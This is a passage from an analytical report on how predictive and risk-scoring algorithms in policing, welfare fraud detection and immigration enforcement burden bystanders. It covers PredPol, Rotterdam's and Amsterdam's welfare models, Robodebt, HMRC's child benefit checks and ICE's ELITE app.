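Ensign and colleagues got a less clear-cut result when they replaced the urn with PredPol's own algorithm. In 300 one-year simulations, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct split. The simulations are therefore better evidence that PredPol's forecasts are unreliable when it learns from crimes that police discover than that it will always eventually send all officers to one place.

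### Discarding some discoveries

A simple way to correct the loop is to discard a larger share of the incidents from places police visit more often. If the tool sends officers to A on 90% of days and to B on the other 10%, the department discards 90% of the incidents they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. New records then arrive from A at 0.9 × 0.1 times its crime rate, and from B at 0.1 × 0.9 times its crime rate. The multiplier is 0.09 for both, so the records grow in proportion to actual crime. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

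With this correction, the urn in Ensign and colleagues' simulations converged on the true split. PredPol's forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the right value. A police department could apply the correction without the vendor's help because it only filters the input data.

The correction depends on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search many more people in A than in B, they will find more drugs per visit in A, and the correction will treat the difference as real. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail when records are skewed in this way, as Lum and Isaac found them to be in Oakland.

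### When residents report the crimes

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded to the Oakland study in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. He said the company didn't predict drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, and that it instead used reports of crimes like assault, robbery and car theft. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) similarly argue in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most such software relies on crimes that the public reports, not arrests. They say any feedback loop would lead police back to places where residents are calling for help.

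The urn model partly supports them. Reports arrive from both districts wherever the officer went, so they keep moving the forecast back toward the true crime rates. If reports and discoveries count equally and both follow those rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula implies that the district with the 11% rate would end up with 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. In Oakland, the busiest area would get about 60% instead of 56.7%. These errors are far smaller than the ones that discoveries alone produce.

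Reports don't follow true crime rates perfectly either. Lum points out that communities differ in how readily they call the police, and a forecast based on calls will reproduce those differences. Reports can also depend on where patrols go, for example if residents are more likely to report a crime when an officer is nearby.

### The Los Angeles trial

The main evidence that PredPol reduces crime is the field trial by Mohler and colleagues, which ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose squares to patrol, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

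The algorithm correctly predicted the locations of 4.2% of these crimes, compared with 2.2% for the analysts. In a separate test in Kent, England, where officers saw neither map, the algorithm predicted 9.8% of crimes in one district and the analyst predicted 6.8%. In another district, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%.

Mohler and colleagues also estimate that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4% relative to having no directed patrols, rather than relative to using the analysts' maps. They reached the figure by comparing the number of crimes each day with the minutes officers spent in the marked squares. On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime, which works out to 4.3 fewer crimes a week per division. The estimated effect on analyst days was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

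The trial assigned the maps at random, but officers patrolled the marked squares in their spare time, and they might have had less of it on days with a lot of crime. Crime would then be lower on days with more patrol time, even if the patrols had no effect. In the Foothill division, officers used each kind of map for 62 days, and the crimes counted in scoring the maps numbered 346 on algorithm days and 347 on analyst days. Brantingham and colleagues concede that the data can't show that crime fell more under the algorithm than under the analysts.

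Two of the trial's authors had co-founded PredPol, and three more served on its board of advisors. The research organization RAND tested a different place-based model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review.

The algorithm tested in Los Angeles also gives a stolen car and a theft from a car the same weight, although by the figures Mohler and colleagues use, the first costs society $11,398 and the second $3,812. In the terms of the earlier ranking model, it ignores v(a), the value of a hit. Their estimate that PredPol could save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year also ignores h(a), the harm to bystanders. It includes the costs of crime to victims, police, courts and offenders, but not the harm to residents whom patrols stop without cause.

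### Arrests during the trial

Brantingham and colleagues later used the same trial to study arrests. The figures for algorithm days in North Hollywood are adjusted because officers there used the algorithm's map on fewer days.

| Division | Arrests in marked squares, analyst days | Arrests in marked squares, algorithm days | Arrests in whole division, analyst days | Arrests in whole division, algorithm days |
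|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 1,016 | 1,092 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 1,614 | 1,531 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 2,840 | 2,702 |

Arrests in the marked squares roughly doubled when the algorithm, rather than analysts, chose the squares, but arrests across each division hardly changed. The algorithm's squares also had more crime, and officers made no more arrests per crime there than in the analysts' squares.

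The racial makeup of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Within the squares, arrests rose from 82 to 182 for Black people, from 67 to 112 for Latino people, and from 20 to 32 for white people. The differences between these increases could easily be due to chance, but with so few arrests of white people, the trial could also have missed a fairly large effect.

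This is good evidence against the claim that the software made arrests in Los Angeles much more biased than they already were. Brantingham and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the arrests were unbiased before. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest. By their figures, arrests are only 1.6% of the LAPD's 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public, so the study leaves out most of what a bystander would experience.

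### What patrols change inside the squares

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) looked more closely at the marked squares in an unnamed American jurisdiction with over a million residents. In November 2019, the police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed its map. The software kept producing the old map in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that were only on the old map, which officers no longer saw.

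The patrols seem to have prevented crime. Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, compared with an average of 9.3, and did not appear to move to neighboring squares. This supports PredPol more strongly than the Los Angeles trial does, although Jabri had no records of where officers actually went.

There was also weaker evidence that traffic incidents increased, by about 0.8 per 1,000 squares from an average of 1.7. Officers have a lot of discretion over traffic stops. Black people bore a disproportionate share of the additional traffic arrests, though this evidence was weak too. For serious violent crime, arrests of white people fell in the marked squares while arrests of Black people showed no clear change.

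These results suggest that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes the tool learns from. When patrols deter burglaries, fewer burglaries enter the records, so the tool sends officers elsewhere and the loop corrects itself. If the tool learned from traffic offenses, patrols would record more offenses wherever they went, and the tool would keep sending them back. Calls about gunfire, which PredPol did use in this jurisdiction, also roughly doubled in the patrolled squares. Either residents or officers could have made those calls, so even data that looks like reports from the public can depend on where the police are.

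### The residents of a marked square

The bystanders are people who live in or pass through the marked squares and have committed no crime. Police may stop or search some of them as suspects, and the rest live with more patrols on their street. Unlike the families in the tax case, they also stand to gain from the tool, because many victims of local crime live in those squares too.

Nearly everyone an officer meets in a marked square is a bystander. Jabri's average of 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 squares means that no such crime was reported in a marked square on about 99% of shifts. The figure was even higher in Plainfield, New Jersey, where The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions for places that police had not patrolled. Fewer than 100 matched a crime reported later. Forecasts with a success rate below 0.5% can still be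 useful, because a small area rarely has a crime on any given shift and the software only needs to be more accurate than the alternatives. But being in a marked square is very weak grounds for suspecting anyone.

The same residents also face this attention repeatedly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm marked 97% of one day's squares again the next day and 62% again 30 days later. Analysts marked 27% and 3% of their squares again over the same intervals. An algorithm that predicts crime better than an analyst may concentrate the burden on fewer blocks.

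The Markup's 2021 investigation examined who lives where PredPol predicts crime, using 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties. In 20 of these places, most white residents lived in neighborhoods that received fewer predictions than the median, or none. The same was true of Black residents in only 4 places and Latino residents in 7. In 27 places, low-income households were overrepresented in the neighborhoods with the most predictions.

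PredPol knew about this kind of disparity. One of its founders led a 2018 study which estimated that, if Indianapolis used the algorithm, Latino residents would face two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to shrink the gap with some loss of accuracy. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that doing so would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates." That is a serious argument if the patrols prevent crime, but the company would need to weigh the protection against the harm from stops, which nobody has measured.

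The Markup cites two studies on the effects of heavy policing. One found that extra policing of crime hot spots in New York lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there. Another found that the more often police stopped young boys, the more likely the boys were to report delinquent behavior up to 18 months later. Both studies concern intensive policing in general, so they indicate what kind of harm to look for but don't show how much PredPol caused.

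PredPol's maps may also have had little influence on patrols. The Markup obtained usable arrest records from 11 departments and found that arrest rates in a predicted area were about the same on days with and without a prediction. Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* reports that only Plainfield supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted areas, and that this data was sparse. It also reports that prosecutors who responded to a survey had never heard of the software being part of a case. A defendant might therefore never learn that the officer was there because of a forecast.

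### Use and regulation today

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, and ArnoldIT's *Predictive Analytics and Law Enforcement* (2023) reported that the company would go out of business at the end of 2023. Several customers had already stopped using its software. Plainfield hardly used it before dropping it, and police in Richmond, California, didn't renew their contract because they could find no evidence that it worked.

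American agencies continue to use other kinds of prediction. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted an investigation by the news site 404 Media into secretive Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. These units choose people instead of places, so the feedback could follow a person from one stop to the next. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes American departments increasingly using AI to draft reports and analyze evidence.

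In Britain, the campaign group Liberty says police use algorithms to predict where crime will happen, who will commit it and who the victims will be. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for mandatory independent testing before police use any AI system on the public, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a regulator that could enforce these rules. Liberty also wants people to be told when AI has influenced a decision about them.

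Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned assessing a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't generally cover forecasts about places, so it would still allow a map like PredPol's, even if the map sent police to the same residents every day.

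## Benefit fraud detection in the Netherlands and Australia

Welfare agencies also use software to decide whom to check. Some systems give each recipient a risk score, much as the IRS does for credit audits, and others compare records from two agencies and flag people whose records disagree. Officials usually say the systems target fraud, but they also pick up honest mistakes. The people flagged depend on payments that the agency may stop.

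### How Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients

Rotterdam, the second-largest Dutch city, pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it used a machine learning model to help choose which recipients to investigate. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later persuaded the city to hand over the model. The city also accidentally sent them the training data, without names, in the code of some charts.

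The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighborhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. It processed them with 500 decision trees, each containing up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman. Each tree corrected some of the earlier trees' errors, and together they produced a score from 0 to 1. Each year, the city investigated roughly 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients.

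Rotterdam told the journalists that it wanted to notice changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. The model used a proxy for this goal, the chance that an investigator would find a violation, so it could not learn who was receiving too little.

### What the model learned from

The training data covered people the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud." The "yes fraud" label included accidental violations. Someone who forgot to report a gift from a relative therefore counted the same as someone with a secret job, as they would in a hit rate, and the model learned to predict both.

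The people Rotterdam investigated in the past are also a poor sample of welfare recipients. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, but when the city investigated people at random, it found violations in only about 21% of cases. It had chosen many of the others because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a group it had decided to investigate, such as young men on welfare in one neighborhood.

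Lighthouse Reports points out that these methods could create false patterns. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose men and women break the rules equally often, and 60% of investigations prompted by tips find a violation, compared with 20% of neighborhood investigations. If tips prompted 80% of the investigations of women but only 20% of those of men, the records would show violations by 52% of the investigated women and 28% of the investigated men. A model trained on these records would treat being a woman as a sign of fraud. Rotterdam also retrained its model every year on data that included the model's own selections, which risked a feedback loop like those found in predictive policing.

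The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than anything else, and younger people got higher scores.

### Which traits raised the score

Lighthouse Reports tested the model in two ways. In the simpler test, the journalists compared the scores of people with and without a trait. In the other, they made copies of the data that differed only in one trait, for example with everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. This isolates the effect of the trait from everything that tends to go with it.

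When the journalists changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made them 2.2 times as likely to score that high. Parents were overrepresented in the top tenth by a factor of 1.7, but only by 1.09 when the journalists isolated the effect of having one child, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share. Combining traits had a larger effect, with a migrant mother more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to get a high score.

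These tests don't prove that the scores were wrong, because the city withheld the labels and nobody outside could check whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. People who read Dutch badly may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms. But in that case the model would be sending investigators to people who had trouble with the paperwork, whose mistakes are probably easier to find than carefully hidden fraud.

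The city could have noticed the disparities earlier, because its code included a test for whether the model overselected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it never used the test. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the model's categories with some knowledge of Dutch welfare history would have revealed its biases before anyone ran it.

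### How often the model was right

According to Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding violations. If random checks find a violation 21% of the time, the model's hit rate would be about 32%. Of 1,000 people the model selected for investigation, around 315 would have broken a rule and 685 would have done nothing wrong. Random selection would find 210 people who had broken a rule.

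Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's accuracy curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing." That seems a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, because 105 extra hits would matter to a city with few investigators. But the city would get those hits by investigating the same kinds of people every year, whereas random checks spread the burden over everyone on welfare.

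### Investigated and cleared

Some investigations involve only bank statements and proof of address. In others, investigators visit people's homes, where they reportedly go through the laundry and count toothbrushes to see who lives there.

Wired's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61. Rotterdam investigated her in 2015 and again in 2021, when the algorithm selected her, and found no wrongdoing either time. She had to explain why her brother sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The second case took more than five months to close. She says the investigations drove her to suicidal thoughts, but the city's data records a case like hers only as "no fraud."

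Wired also describes a man it calls Oran, whom the city accused of fraud over a loan from a relative. The city ordered him to forfeit €6,000, and he spent three years in court before he cleared his name and got the money back. Officials, not the algorithm, had selected him as part of a group of single men, so the harm came from how the city investigated and punished people.

The algorithm selected at most a third of the people Rotterdam investigated each year. The city issued 2,400 penalties in 2019 and 749 in 2021, after it began making its welfare system easier to deal with. It has also relaxed its rules on gifts from friends and family. That probably protected more people than a better model would have. Rotterdam stopped using the algorithm in 2021, and in 2023 it was choosing people at random while it worked on a replacement.

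### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Harsh rules did far more damage in another Dutch case. The national tax authorities pay parents a childcare benefit, and their campaign against fraudulent claims led the government to resign in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the algorithm the authorities used.

The Dutch childcare benefit covers up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for high-income families. The authorities pay it in advance and work out the exact amount later. In 2013 they adopted a risk classification model, which gave an application a higher score the more it resembled past applications that officials had judged incorrect. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, who couldn't see the reasons for the score.

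The score included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher scores. The Dutch government told Amnesty that this didn't make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly answered that scoring people partly by whether they are Dutch is scoring them by nationality.

When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended its benefit and asked for more evidence. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer.

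Rules separate from the model determined what happened next. The authorities could reclaim the whole benefit if a signature was missing or if parents paid their own share of the costs late or incompletely. Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €10,000 and pay €100 too little of their own share. The poorer family would have to repay €9,600 and the richer one about €3,330. If an official had also labeled them as fraudsters, any debt above €3,000 would automatically count as deliberate or grossly negligent, so neither family could repay in installments.

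A perfectly accurate model would not have helped these two families, because both had made a mistake. The rules also distorted how the authorities measured success. They had to show that their new methods recovered enough money to pay for themselves, and by that measure, recovering €9,600 over a €100 error would look very successful. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive to seize money whether or not the accusation was right. Poor families were also the most profitable to pursue, because they had received the most.

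Officials did some of the profiling by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. By June 2021 the government had compensated about 70,000 children, who were clearly nearby bystanders. Nobody has established how many of these families the model selected. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal, and Lighthouse Reports says the extent of its role is still unclear.

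### The SyRI ruling

Secrecy was also an issue in a Dutch court case about SyRI, a system that officials at the social affairs ministry devised in 2014. It combined records from several government bodies to find people who resembled those already caught committing fraud. Privacy groups, a trade union federation and several individuals sued the state, arguing that SyRI made ordinary people suspects without reason.

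In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The judges said the system could lead to discrimination and that its secrecy made it hard to monitor. A newspaper had earlier reported that it was unclear whether SyRI had found any fraud in four areas that used it, so the state may have intruded on residents' privacy without evidence that the system worked.

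### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example of an agency choosing what was easy. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. The scheme only loosely fits the definition of a decision aid, because the department intended most cases to be handled without an official.

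Australian law sets many benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight. The department didn't have those figures from employers, but the tax office could supply each person's pay for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Take the person's annual pay from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of the year.
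3. Compare the result with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the averaged figure is higher, ask the person to prove that they reported correctly.
5. If they can't, demand repayment.

In a hypothetical example, a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and goes on benefits for the other 13. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The worker reports everything correctly.

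| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | n/a | $200 |
| False overpayment per fortnight | n/a | $400 |

The worker owes nothing, but the department would claim a debt of 13 × $400, or $5,200. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $5,720.

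A second person, who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits for 13 fortnights and reported no income, really was overpaid $5,200. Both people earned $26,000 that year, so no amount of computing power could tell them apart using only the tax office's annual figure.

Averaging is also much more likely to create a false debt than to hide a real one. People tend to claim benefits when they earn less than usual, so their average income for the year is usually higher than their income while claiming.

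### Moving the work to recipients

Before Robodebt, the department averaged incomes only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Compliance officers examined the file, talked to the recipient and used their legal powers to get information from employers. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that Robodebt instead made recipients disprove the department's figure, often with payslips from up to five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the findings.

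Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have demanded these documents itself. Leaving the search to the recipient kept the cost of that work out of the department's budget, so each check looked almost free.

Because checks now cost so little, the department could run far more of them. It had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, and the commission thought those reviews had probably found most of the real overpayments. The first stage of Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many a year, so the extra cases were likely to be the least promising. The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from the scheme.

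If a recipient didn't reply, the department counted that against them, as the IRS did in its audits by mail. It averaged their income and raised a debt, which it could then collect by deducting money from their benefits, taking their tax refund or sending debt collectors.

### What officials knew

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and claimed that the government would not change how it assessed income.

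The department also had evidence from its own pilot but went ahead. The commission concluded from the pilot's results that 60% of the planned checks could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The department's managers measured success by the "numbers of reviews completed and the amount of savings achieved," and a false debt increased both figures.

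Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined Robodebt in 2017 and found that it complied with the law. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another had misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. The scheme's faults were simple enough that an honest description might have stopped it. The Commission classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct but had too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution.

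### Who paid for Robodebt

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The average false or unproven debt was about $4,100. Some of these people did owe money, since the settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debts were at least as large as the amount taken from them. But the department had no lawful basis for claiming a debt from income averaging alone, even when the person owed money.

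According to BBC's *Robodebt*, many people took out loans, sold their cars or used their savings to pay. The Royal Commission knew of a number of suicides among people with alleged debts. It concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money."

The government has refunded the money and canceled the debts. It paid $112 million in a first settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved another $475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* said in October that the first new payments would go out by March 2027. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. These people never received a letter from the department, and the original lawsuit left them out. Schemes of this kind rarely compensate bystanders.

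The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, so that independent experts could examine them, and give people a clear way to challenge the results. It also recommended that anyone designing a compliance program first record which vulnerable people it might affect, a simple form of impact assessment.

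### The case for automated checks

Agencies have too few investigators to check everyone, and they lose public money to fraud, though estimates of how much vary widely. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) notes that consulting firms, which often sell the software, put welfare fraud at nearly 5% of benefit spending, while some national auditors put it at 0.2% to 0.4%. An agency that believes the higher figure will accept much more harm from its checks than one that believes the lower.

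Some tools appear to find many cases of fraud. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that half of 100 people flagged by software that several Dutch councils used were cheating. The other 50 had done nothing wrong. Random checks in Rotterdam found a much lower rate, 21%, but the councils may have had more fraud to begin with.

Finding mistakes early can also help the person who made them. Rotterdam argued that the longer an overpayment goes unnoticed, the more the recipient has to pay back. This is a good reason to check recipients often, provided the agency corrects the payment without treating them as criminals.

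Another argument is that a score does little harm by itself. Annika Jacobsen, who runs the data mining unit of Denmark's benefits agency, asked a reporter whether it violates anyone to be "in the stomach of the machine." Copenhagen selects for further investigation only 13% of the cases her unit flags, so most people who are flagged may never hear about it. Many would still object to the state combing through their private lives, as the SyRI judges did. But Jacobsen is right that a careful second look can prevent much of the damage from a bad flag.

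Human selection is biased too, as the treatment of Ghanaian parents shows. A fair evaluation therefore compares an algorithm with the officials it would replace, as Amsterdam did.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to screen new welfare applications. It was supposed to reduce the number of applicants investigated, increase the share of investigations that found problems, avoid bias and outperform caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the result, using test data that the city agreed to analyze for the journalists.

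The model used only 15 pieces of information, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnicity, and its designers chose a type of algorithm whose workings people can follow. But like Rotterdam's model, it learned from past investigations. More than half of the cases in its training data were labeled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

The city first tried the model on old applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether the model was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure of bias.

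| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that they were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. The third row is the product of the first two, for example 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%.

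Amsterdam chose to equalize the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a sensible way to count wrongly identified bystanders, whom a hit rate leaves out. One weakness is that a city can equalize the burden by wrongly flagging more people from the group that had borne less of it.

To correct the bias, the designers retrained the model with more weight on past cases of Western applicants who deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who didn't, and less weight on the rest. On the old applications, this removed most of the gap between the two groups, but it made the model worse for full-time parents.

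From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations rose, but their success rate was about the same as caseworkers had achieved. The city abandoned the model in November 2023.

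Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations happened because the model had learned from data in which problems were very common, which led the city to set the score needed for a flag too low. Raising that score would, in its view, have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The pilot suggests that testing a model on old cases can't establish how it will treat new applicants, even when the city is trying hard to be fair.

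Some of the people Smart Check would have scored had objected to it from the start. According to Lighthouse Reports' overview of its investigation, the city consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticized the project.

### Child benefit and travel records in Britain

A recent British scheme repeated one of Robodebt's mistakes by acting on a mismatch before asking the claimant about it. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. IBTimes UK's *HMRC Child Benefits Crackdown Backfires* explains that parents can lose it if they leave the country for more than eight weeks, or twelve in exceptional cases. HMRC therefore began comparing its list of claimants with the Home Office's travel records.

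After a pilot in 2024, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended the families' Child Benefit payments. The Home Office travel data often failed to show that parents had come home from short trips. In one case, the data showed a mother on a flight she had never checked in for because she was in the hospital with sepsis, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit*. Families had to fill in a form with 70 questions to get their money back.

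The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that by April 2026 HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the families, about 14,000, were eligible after all. The audit office, which examines public spending for Parliament, also notes that HMRC's performance measures focused on compliance outcomes.

By those measures, the scheme did well. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives estimated savings of £60 million. That is less than half of what HMRC first assumed for the year, but it is a return of £14 for every pound spent, compared with the £3 the government usually expects. The savings would be smaller if some of the remaining 41% were eligible families who hadn't managed to reply.

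Even so, the checks may well have been worth doing. If the £60 million figure is right, the harm to each wrongly suspended family would have to average more than £4,000 to outweigh it. The stronger objection is that most of this harm was unnecessary. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that HMRC has since apologized and agreed to give families a month to respond before it stops their payments. HMRC restarted the checks more cautiously in March 2026.

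That month of warning costs very little. Child benefit averages about £160 a month per family, based on National Audit Office spending figures. If HMRC had waited a month in 2025, and every family it hadn't confirmed as eligible was ineligible, it would have paid about £1.6 million more, some of which it could have reclaimed. In return, 14,000 families would have had a chance to explain before they lost any money.

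## Immigration arrests guided by the ELITE app in Oregon

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, find some of their leads with ELITE, a mapping app made by the data company Palantir. A wrong lead can put someone in a cell in another state. How officers use the app became public mainly because a farmworker sued after her arrest in Oregon and a judge made the officers testify.

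### What ELITE shows

ELITE shows possible deportation targets on a map and provides a dossier on each one, according to internal ICE material described in 404 Media's *'ELITE'*. It also gives each person's current address a confidence score from 0 to 100. The addresses come from several sources, including the federal health department.

404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reproduces a version of the app's manual. The manual describes ELITE as a way to find high-value targets, but an officer testified that teams go where the map shows many people close together, at addresses where they probably still live.

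In the earlier ranking model, a likely address raises p(a), the chance of a hit, and a dense site lowers c(a), the effort per arrest. Neither indicates v(a), the value of arresting that particular person.

The address score doesn't measure whether ICE may deport the person. ELITE plots people with what officers call an "immigration nexus". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* explains that, according to testimony, this could mean little more than some past contact with immigration authorities, and could cover people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens. A naturalized citizen at a correct address could therefore have a score of 100, even though ICE has no power to deport them.

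Suppose the map shows 40 people at an apartment complex, each with a 50% chance of still living there, and ICE could lawfully deport 30% of them. A team that goes there can expect to find 20 people, 6 of them deportable and 14 not. Across town, the map shows one man with a deportation order, a conviction for a violent crime, and an address score of 90. A team that wants as many arrests as possible will choose the complex. These numbers are invented, and the share of people on the real map who are deportable is not public.

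The addresses can be wrong too. Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* quotes an officer identified as JB, who testified, "The app could say 100%, and it's wrong," and called ELITE a tool that gives probabilities. The judge also highlighted testimony that its leads were generally "not accurate", though nobody has published an error rate.

No public information shows that ELITE itself ranks sites by how many arrests they would yield. The app may only display the pins and scores, leaving officers to pick out the dense clusters. In that case, the preference for easy arrests comes from the officers, and different instructions could lead them to choose isolated pins instead.

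### The Woodburn operation

Woodburn is a heavily Latino farming town in Oregon's Willamette Valley. Early on October 30, 2025, an ICE team watched an apartment complex there after receiving what officers called "intelligence" from the agency's Portland field office.

In a group chat, one officer called the complex "target rich". According to testimony, this meant that several vehicles there had owners with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Officers picked license plates at random and sent the numbers to a colleague, who ran them through a database.

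The team then saw a man get into a white van. They checked its plate, concluded that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming that the owner was driving. They didn't know who any of the passengers were. Workers in farm towns often commute in vans like this one, but an officer later testified that it seemed suspicious because it had tinted windows and no commercial markings, and because people were getting into it early in the morning.

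The officers stopped the van and detained seven people, according to Que Onda Magazine's *ICE Surveillance App and Arrest Targets Revealed in Oregon Lawsuit*. One was a woman known in court papers as M-J-M-A-. An officer photographed her and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. It returned only a "similar person", and he testified that he wasn't sure it was her. A second search returned someone else. ICE arrested her anyway and took her to a detention center in Tacoma, Washington, 144 miles from Oregon.

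Mobile Fortify could not have justified the stop, since the officers used it only after stopping the van. It also couldn't establish her identity, which the judge noted would take fingerprints. An uncertain match might have been a reason to let her go, but the officers carried on at every stage despite having only a weak lead.

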